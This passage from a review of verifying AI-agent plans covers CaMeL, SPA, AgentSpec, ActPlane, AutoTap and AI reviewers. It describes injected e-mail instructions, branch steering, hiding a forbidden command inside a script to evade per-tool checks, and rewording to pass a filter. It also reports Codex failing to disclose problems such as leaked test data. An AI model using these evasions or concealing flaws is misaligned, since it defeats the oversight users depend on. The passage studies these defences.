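2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the e-mail with the invoice, but the planning model never sees it.
3. A second model reads the e-mail and returns the amount and the account number. It can't use tools or change the program.
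4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it.
5. Before sending the payment, the interpreter compares these labels with the payment tool's policy. If the policy accepts account numbers only from a trusted source, a number taken from an e-mail fails the check and the payment doesn't go out.

If the e-mail also contains the words "forward the whole inbox to this address", the second model may be fooled, but the program has no line that forwards anything. Garby and colleagues examined how much protection this gives across 144 combinations of 16 simulated banking tasks and nine attacks. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a program for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the program might already include the action the attacker needed, such as a payment, so the attacker would only have to change the recipient. The labels are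 meant to catch these cases.

These checks also block many legitimate tasks. The Acme payment fails in step 5 even if the invoice is genuine, because the account number has to come from the invoice. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, without any attack. With the policy checks on, it completed 18 of the 48 runs, about half as many as with them off. Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, completed 53% of a wider range of tasks without data-flow checks and 29% with them. They attribute most of the drop to plans that used outside data in actions requiring trusted data, which many ordinary requests also involve.

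One way to recover the lost tasks is to allow exceptions and make them visible. In the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the planning model can write "endorse" in the program to mark outside data as trustworthy at that point. This agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The word "endorse" would be a good place for a human reviewer to start reading, since it marks where the program relies on data that nobody has seen yet.

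These systems don't need anyone to approve the program, because they treat the user's request as trustworthy and aim to keep outsiders from changing what follows from it. Someone who read the program could rely on its steps and their order, but the program may be hard to read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexibility makes CaMeL's programs hard even for software to check, and recommends a simpler language with explicit conditions and loops that can't run forever. SPA has moved in this direction. Its plans use only six kinds of step, and software checks where data could flow before the first step runs.

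The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL updates its labels only on lines it runs, so a program can reveal something private through a line it skips. Suppose a program sets "rich" to "yes", then changes it to "no" unless the bank balance is above some amount. If it is, the program skips the change, so "rich" keeps its public label and the program can send the answer to anyone.

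### Plans with forty branches

A program written in advance must also cover whatever the agent might come across. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it must write a branch for every situation it expects, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie banner. CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines and four branches in tests with simpler tools, but 213 lines and 40 branches for computer use. About half of the computer-use plan was fallbacks that went unused in any one run. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

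Many people misjudge two-rule programs, so few would reliably check 40 branches. Even those who did could not know which branches would run. At each fork, a second model answers a question about the screen, such as "Is a cookie banner visible?", and the interpreter follows the branch for that answer. Foerster and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit this by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner, an attack they call branch steering. The agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website while still following the plan. They had left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to apply to clicks because the same click can close a banner or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

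### When the plan is a set of limits

Limits let the agent improvise and intervene only when it attempts something on a list. AgentSpec, a language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed for this purpose, uses rules that look much like trigger-action rules. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and this rule applies:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
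- **Check:** the recipient is not a family member.
- **Enforcement:** the user inspects the transfer and allows or stops it.

The agent sends the money without asking if Bob is the user's son, but has to wait if Bob is a new colleague. Other rules can stop the agent outright, make it take a set action, or have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider barely limits the agent, since the model that was about to make the mistake still makes the decision.

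Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent, including a simulated household robot and a self-driving system. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, such as pouring water on a laptop. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The self-driving system, with the rules on, obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law.

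The third agent wrote and ran computer code in response to risky requests. The paper's counts add up to 333 programs flagged by the rules, out of 422 the agent tried to run. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, because the 58 programs there turned out not to contain the fault in question. Excluding those programs, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers, standing in for the user, judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. These are good results, but for the code agent and the robot, Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests covered, and a rule can't stop a danger its author didn't think of.

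A reader of the transfer rule also sees only the name of the check, not the code behind it. The code for "is a family member" might compare account numbers, or it might just look for the name Bob, in which case the new colleague gets the money too. To know what they have approved, the reader has to look at the code or trust whoever wrote it.

Where the software checks the agent's actions also matters. Many systems check each request to use a tool. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActPlane* that a coding agent can put a forbidden command inside a script and then ask to run the script, which looks harmless. Their system runs its checks in the core of the operating system, where it can detect the command when the script runs it. With safety rules loaded in advance, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that agents otherwise showed in a test with 361 office and personal tasks.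 However, a rule that identifies a program by name will miss another program that does the same thing.

Some products treat parts of a plan as advice and enforce others. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's business agent CUGA, which receives "playbooks" of recommended steps as advice but also has enforced approval gates. After the agent writes code for a task, software scans it for sensitive tools and pauses before any of it runs. In the paper's demonstration, a filter blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. A reworded request gets past the filter, and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the gate holds the code until a person decides. Because a playbook is only advice, approving one does not determine what the agent will do, whereas approving code at the gate does.

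### What a binding plan leaves open

Even software that enforces rules perfectly will enforce a rule that misstates what its owner wanted. AI models often write the wrong rule for a home, and Wang and colleagues saw similar errors when they had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write AgentSpec rules. o1's rule for preventing unsafe results from pouring liquids banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Its rule for slowing a car in fog or rain limited the speed only in the fast lane.

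Written instructions often lack the detail needed to enforce them. Zheng and colleagues collected the instructions for AI agents from 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 that a computer could in principle check. Only 26.4% of these were complete enough to enforce as written. "Run the full test suite before committing" depends on which tests the project has, and "do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what someone has approved in the current session. In ActPlane, the agent usually fills in such details and so decides part of what the rule means. ActPlane still prevents the agent's own rules from weakening rules loaded earlier by someone with more authority.

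The tools and surroundings can also change after approval. R1 turns on the air conditioning above 26 °C, but it will behave differently if someone moves the thermometer to a sunny windowsill. The effect of the transfer rule changes whenever someone edits the list of family members. A software update can change what a tool does without changing its name. In one version of SPA, the plan specifies only the abilities it needs, such as sending a message, and software matches them to installed tools afterwards. Someone who reads the plan before then won't know which tools it will use.

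Approval also covers only what a program does, not why the model proposed it. A model could propose R5 because couriers need to get in, or because a web page it read contained a hidden instruction to get the front door open, and the rule would look the same. As long as an interpreter runs R5 exactly as written, the model's reason doesn't affect when the door unlocks. But it could greatly affect the next program the model writes, or any step that an approved program leaves for the model to decide.

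### A rule in which a model decides both halves

An office might approve the rule "IF an email looks urgent THEN reply suitably". It has the form of a trigger-action rule, and an interpreter can enforce it strictly, so the agent can't delete emails or answer one it hasn't judged urgent. But both the condition and the action are open-ended, because a model's output determines which emails count as urgent and what the reply says.

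Suppose a customer writes, "Our order still hasn't arrived and the wedding is tomorrow." The agent might apologise, promise a refund or e-mail a taxi firm to deliver a second order. A stranger then writes, "Final notice: confirm your bank details today." The agent might judge this urgent too and reply with the details. Someone else politely mentions a smell of gas in the storeroom, and the agent might file the message with the routine post. None of these responses breaks the rule, so an auditor who compared the log with the approved text would find nothing wrong.

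Garby and colleagues tested an even more open-ended task, asking agents to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a loop that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded in two runs. The interpreter executed the program as written both times, but the program let the file's contents determine the actions.

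The office can close some of the gaps by rewriting its rule:

| Rule | What a reader can check in advance | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|
| IF an email looks urgent THEN reply suitably | Very little | Nothing |
| IF an email arrives WHILE its subject contains "urgent" THEN reply suitably | Which e-mails get a reply | Replies to urgent e-mails without that word |
| IF an email looks urgent THEN send whichever of three fixed replies fits best | Every text that can go out | Answers to anything the three texts don't cover |
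| IF an email arrives WHILE its subject contains "urgent" THEN send "We have your message and will answer within one working day" | Which e-mails get a reply, and what it will be | Both of these |

The third rule is a useful compromise because, although a model still makes two decisions, the reader can see every possible result and judge whether the worst would be acceptable. An office could also let the model write the reply freely but limit what information it contains. With labels like CaMeL's, software could refuse to send any reply containing information from the company's own files. This would protect the bank details but also prevent the agent from telling the customer where the order is.

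Each step that the office closes lets the reader check more but leaves the agent less able to handle what people write. Anyone can read the last rule in a few seconds and know what the agent will send, but the rule does little more than an out-of-office message. The first rule might run a whole help desk, but even a careful reader will learn almost nothing from it about what the agent will tell customers.

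## Which aids help reviewers catch more?

If a householder can't trace seven rules in their head, software can do some of the tracing. The householder still has to contribute, for example by stating what must never happen, judging a warning, or thinking of a situation worth testing.

### Checking rules against a property

Zhang (2022), in *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs*, describes AutoTap, a tool that checks and repairs rules against a property such as "the front door should never be unlocked while nobody is home". The user builds the sentence from menus, and AutoTap turns it into linear temporal logic:

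¬F(nobody home ∧ front door unlocked)

F means "at some time, now or later", so the formula forbids every moment at which both are true. AutoTap then works in three steps:

1. It builds a diagram of every state the relevant devices can be in and every event that can change that state, including events caused by existing rules.
2. It finds every step in the diagram that leads from a state where the property holds to one that breaks it. Zhang calls these steps bridges.
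3. For each bridge, it either changes the rule that causes the step or adds a rule that immediately reverses its effect.

Dealing with every bridge guarantees that the house satisfies the property. Leaving all other steps alone lets the house still do everything else it could do before. Without that second requirement, a tool could satisfy the property by never unlocking the door.

### One check, step by step

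Only two of the householder's seven rules can move the front door: R5, which unlocks it for a delivery message, and R7, which locks it at 19:00. The check can ignore the other five. It needs to know only whether the door is locked and whether anyone is home, which makes four states, one of them forbidden. Three steps lead into the forbidden state, and Zhang's method gives a repair for each:

| State before | Event | Repair |
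|---|---|---|
| Door locked, nobody home | A delivery message arrives and R5 unlocks the door | Add "WHILE somebody is home" to R5 |
| Door unlocked, somebody home | The last person leaves | IF the last person leaves WHILE front door is unlocked THEN lock front door |
| Door locked, nobody home | Someone unlocks the door by key or phone | IF front door unlocks WHILE nobody is home THEN lock front door |

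The repaired program passes, but the householder may not like it. The first repair keeps couriers out whenever the house is empty, which may be when R5 was most useful. The third repair could lock the door on a resident who has just turned the key, if the house registers people only once they are inside. Both problems come from the property, which was probably stricter than the householder intended.

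The program also still has faults that the property doesn't cover, because this kind of check finds only violations of properties that somebody thought to state. A stranger's message can unlock the door while the family is asleep, and the hall camera never comes back on.

AutoTap also accepts a breach if a rule ends it at once. For example, when the last person leaves, the door is unlocked until the lock responds, so it stays unlocked if the lock's battery is flat.

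### Stating properties instead of writing rules

Zhang compared properties with rules in an online study of 78 people. Each person was randomly assigned to write either rules or properties for seven of 14 everyday tasks. On every task, people writing properties were correct more often than people writing rules, and the difference was statistically significant for five.

Properties helped most clearly when a task needed several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on the drawstring of open curtains. The single property "the vacuum should never be on while the curtains are open" solves this. People writing rules needed one for the vacuum starting while the curtains are open and another for the curtains opening while the vacuum is running. Fewer than 5% of them wrote both, while more than 55% of those using properties solved the task.

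Participants still rated the property tool as slightly less usable than the rule editor (63.2 versus 70.4 out of 100), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The tasks probably favoured properties, because Zhang based them on properties people had asked for in an earlier survey. Properties also caused mistakes. Some people wrote that the open curtains and the running vacuum "should always occur together", which would start the vacuum whenever the curtains opened. Participants in McCall and colleagues' study often failed with the same template. One task needed two properties or six rules, and everyone missed some of the cases it had to cover.

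These participants were writing instructions, so the study doesn't show how well people review a finished program with AutoTap's help. Another of Zhang's tests is closer to reviewing, though it involved no reviewers. Zhang made 25 faulty versions of ten correct programs by changing, adding or deleting parts, and gave AutoTap the property each program should satisfy. AutoTap repaired 23 of the 25 faulty versions.

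AutoTap's repair restored the original program in only 13 cases. When the fault was a changed trigger, condition or action, it did so in just two of 14 cases. It often left the altered rule in place and enforced the property in some other way. If an AI model chooses the wrong sensor, a program can therefore pass the check with the wrong rule still running.

The two failures involved faults like a rule that set the thermostat to 81 °F whenever it rose above the permitted 80 °F. The rule kept triggering itself, so AutoTap treated each breach as momentary and didn't repair it.

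### Warnings about known faults

A tool that looks for common faults doesn't need the householder to state any properties. EUDebug, the warning system that Corno and colleagues tested with 15 students, converts rules into a Petri net. In this diagram, tokens move from triggers to actions, then to any triggers those actions set off. EUDebug finds loops by searching for paths that return to their starting point. To find conflicts and duplicated actions, it puts a token on the new rule's trigger and records every action the token reaches.

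In the householder's program, EUDebug should warn about R1 to R4, which give the air conditioning and the window opposite commands. It would probably not warn about R5 and R6, which form no loop, conflict or duplicate. It also ignores WHILE conditions, so it could falsely warn about two rules whose WHILE conditions are never true together.

After a warning, the students could replay the rules one step at a time. They did so in 28 of 75 cases, often because a problem had too many steps to follow or they had forgotten an earlier rule. Of the seven students who replayed the loop, five explained it correctly, compared with four of the eight who didn't replay it. Corno and colleagues conclude that the replay helped, but the students chose whether to use it, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

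The same research group later tried a more visual design, *My IoT Puzzle* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019), in which triggers and actions are jigsaw pieces. A trigger that already appears in other rules looks worn, to hint that a new rule using it may clash with them. One participant who picked up a worn piece said, "now I'm going to make a mistake, I need to stay focused". The hint doesn't help reviewers spot most chains, because the rules in them have different triggers.

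Six students used the jigsaw design to enter the same 12 rules as in the EUDebug study. They kept the faulty rule unchanged after 3 of 30 warnings, compared with 18 of 75 in the earlier study. But 12 of the 18 earlier cases concerned a harmless rule that changed a lamp's colour, and at most two of the six students kept that rule. The jigsaw design may therefore have made people more likely to obey warnings without making them better at judging which ones mattered.

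### Trying out a situation

*Supporting End-User Debugging of Trigger-Action Rules for IoT Applications*, by Manca, Paternò and colleagues, describes a simulator in which the user sets up a situation, such as 10 p.m. on a rainy evening. Rules that would fire turn green and the others turn pink. Buttons labelled "why" and "why not" show which parts of a rule match the situation. A separate check lists conflicting rules and when they conflict.

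Twenty people who were not professional developers compared existing rules with a description of what the rules should do. They first did three tasks by reading the rules, then repeated them with the tool:

| Fault | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A kitchen light rule covers too few hours | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| A rule confuses an event with a state | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
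| Two rules give a light opposite orders | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the second task, the blinds were supposed to close whenever the temperature rose above 30 °C on a Sunday. One existing rule opened them instead and checked the temperature only when Sunday began. Without the tool, 16 people changed a rule's action but left its trigger wrong. Finding one fault may have made them more likely to miss the other.

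Everyone solved the conflict task with the tool because it named the conflicting rules and the circumstances in which they conflicted. For the other faults, users had to choose a situation that would reveal the fault and work out what the result meant. Some said the tool didn't make clear enough whether the mistake was in the rule or in the situation they had entered.

The improvement can't be credited to the tool alone. Everyone used it second, on tasks they had already tried, because using it first would have given away the answers. They could also keep testing their changes in the second round, but in the first they only wrote down what they would change.

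### Seeing the plan before it runs

In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) tested a display of a robot's planned actions. In their system, Polaris, a person gives the robot a series of goals and planning software works out the actions. The display shows these actions in order on a map before the robot moves, and it needs no imaginary situation.

Thirty-two people had ten minutes to plan how a robot should help them clear up after dinner. The robot had to bring them the dirty dishes, wait for them to wash up, and put the clean dishes in the cupboard. Seventeen people could use the display and 15 could not. The plans made with the display would have left people with significantly less work. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the four objectives the robot achieved or could have achieved. Eight of the 17 people with the display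 and six of the 15 without it made correct or nearly correct plans.

Eight of the people who had the display used it to check or correct their plans, and those plans could achieve an average of 3.6 of the four objectives. Four others ignored the display or only glanced at it, and their plans averaged 0.75. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, since people familiar with robots also tended to make better plans. Another two people relied heavily on the display but couldn't fix their mistakes, and their plans averaged only 0.5.

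Porfirio and colleagues recommend showing such feedback without waiting for the user to ask. The study of repairs in a simulated house supports this, since its participants seldom used the picture of each repair's effects.

A record of past behaviour can also show what a new version of a program would change. If someone made the small edit of adding "WHILE somebody is home" to R5, a record of last month's deliveries would show every courier the new rule would have kept out. Zhang's Trace2TAP proposes rules from records of what people have done by hand, and shows when each rule would have acted.

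In one office, Trace2TAP suggested a rule to turn off the lamp once the door had been closed for three minutes. Before the rule ran, the tool's record already included times when the occupant had closed the door to concentrate, but the occupant apparently didn't recognise the importance of this evidence and chose the rule. The lamp then went off during work. After the occupant had turned it back on several times, the tool suggested adding a condition that there be no movement in the room.

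### Checking an AI model's plan

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) combines an AI planner with a model checker, a formal tool that tests a plan state by state. A user describes a task such as a week's schedule, and GPT-4 drafts a plan and extracts the rules the plan should follow. The user confirms or corrects each rule and uses a slider to set how strict it is. The checker then reports any broken rules so that GPT-4 can try again, for up to three attempts in total.

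Twelve people used the full system and versions with parts removed. They rated the full system higher than GPT-4 alone for plan quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not significantly higher for ease of use. All 12 said confirming the rules gave them a sense of control. These results are opinions, and Lee and colleagues did not count how many plans were correct or how many wrong rules people confirmed.

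There is some evidence that people noticed bad rules. In the version that didn't let them confirm or correct the rules, five people gave up after one or two attempts because the system had misunderstood what they wanted. We don't know how many misunderstandings went unnoticed.

The sense of control may also be partly misplaced, because people confirm an English sentence while the checker uses a formula. One of the paper's example sentences puts a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. The corresponding formula uses F, so it requires at most that the party happen then or at some later time. A plan that moved the party to Thursday would pass, and a user who confirmed the English sentence would have no way to know this.

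GPT-4 also translates both the rules and the plan into the checker's language. If either translation is wrong, the checker can give the wrong answer even if it works perfectly. The sliders can also leave some rules unchecked, since the checker tests a sample of the rules and is less likely to include those with a low strictness setting.

Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026) describe the limits of a similar guarantee more explicitly in *CEDAR*. CEDAR queries a language model about whether various sequences of events would satisfy an instruction, builds a formal rule from the answers, and enforces that rule throughout the run. In the video game Minecraft, an agent had to find diamonds but sleep at night. With CEDAR, it did both in all five trials, while four versions of ordinary code-writing agents did both in none of their 20 combined trials. Chen and colleagues note that CEDAR enforces the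 learned rule exactly, but the rule may miss part of the original instruction.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can also review another model's work without a formal property to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on finished software and records of agents' work. In one test, the model had to find behaviour that an incomplete request had left open. In another, it had to find changes that contradicted the documentation but passed the existing tests. The third used real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The reviewing model saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

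The models worked first from the original material and then with a system that sorted the evidence into groups of related actions. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the model had to identify | Original material | Sorted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the request left open | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Changes from the documentation | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
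| Decisions users later objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

Two other AI models marked these answers, so the scores are not simple catch rates. A stricter measure for the real sessions was how often a reviewer pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence. With the sorted evidence, the best models did so in 61% of sessions. On the original material, the average for three models fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third. The models were therefore least reliable on long records, where human reviewers probably need the most help.

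An imperfect list of doubtful decisions could still be useful, as Pista's list of open decisions was for some spreadsheet users. But if the list leaves out the most dangerous decision, a reviewer who checks only the listed items may do worse than one who reads the whole program.

The evidence that such reviews help people is limited to five examples. Sun and colleagues added a review system to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then reported problems it had not disclosed without the system. In one case, it found that test data had leaked into training and inflated the results. In another, it asked which of two measures mattered more, and the user chose. These examples show that a review can raise useful questions, but they did not test whether people with the system caught more faults than people without it. The real sessions in the study included only decisions that users eventually noticed,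 so we can't tell from them how well models find problems that users never notice.

### Do models miss the same faults?

A second reviewer helps most if it misses different faults from the first. Suppose a person and a model each catch half of 100 faulty programs. Together they would catch 75 if their mistakes were unrelated, but only 50 if they missed the same 50.

The same problem can arise between the model that writes a program and the model that reviews it. A model that interprets "let couriers in" as "unlock for any delivery message" may not flag R5 during review. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models were poor at detecting errors and checking their own output. But those studies used older models, and a model that is generally poor at finding errors doesn't necessarily share the writer's blind spots.

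In the Codex examples, the agent found problems in its own work once the review system directed its attention to them, which is some evidence against a fixed blind spot. But five selected examples can't show how often this works. A better test would have several models review their own programs and one another's, and compare which faults they miss.

A formal checker avoids this problem because it calculates what the rules can do. But it tests only the properties it is given, so if the same model writes both the rules and the properties, the shared misunderstanding could return. It would be safer for a model to suggest properties and awkward cases, for the householder to decide which ones matter, and for a checker to test the rules against them.

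### Which evidence is strongest?

| Aid | People in the study | Comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTap's properties | 78 | A separate group writing rules | Correct answers |
| Polaris's plan display | 32 | A separate group without it | Quality of the plan |
| Manca and colleagues' simulator | 20 | The same people without it, always first | Correct repairs |
| EUDebug's warnings | 15 | None | Choices and explanations |
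| VeriPlan | 12 | The same people with parts removed | Ratings |
| My IoT Puzzle | 6 | None | Choices and explanations |
| AI reviewers | No user study | Original or sorted evidence | Models' answers |

AutoTap has the strongest evidence because its study was the largest, compared separate groups and measured whether people were right. But the study supports stating properties as an alternative to writing rules, so the benefit to reviewers is an inference. Naming a specific conflict also looks promising, since all 20 people in Manca and colleagues' study could fix the conflict once it was named, although the order of the tasks exaggerates the gain.

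The evidence for plan displays is weaker. There was one significant result in a group of 32, and many people barely used the display. VeriPlan's ratings are evidence that people liked it. The studies of EUDebug and My IoT Puzzle can't show that either tool improved on reading the rules alone, because they were too small and lacked the necessary comparison. None of these studies asked people to accept or reject a mix of sound and faulty AI-written programs with and without an aid, so we don't know how the aids would affect catch rates and false alarms in that setting.
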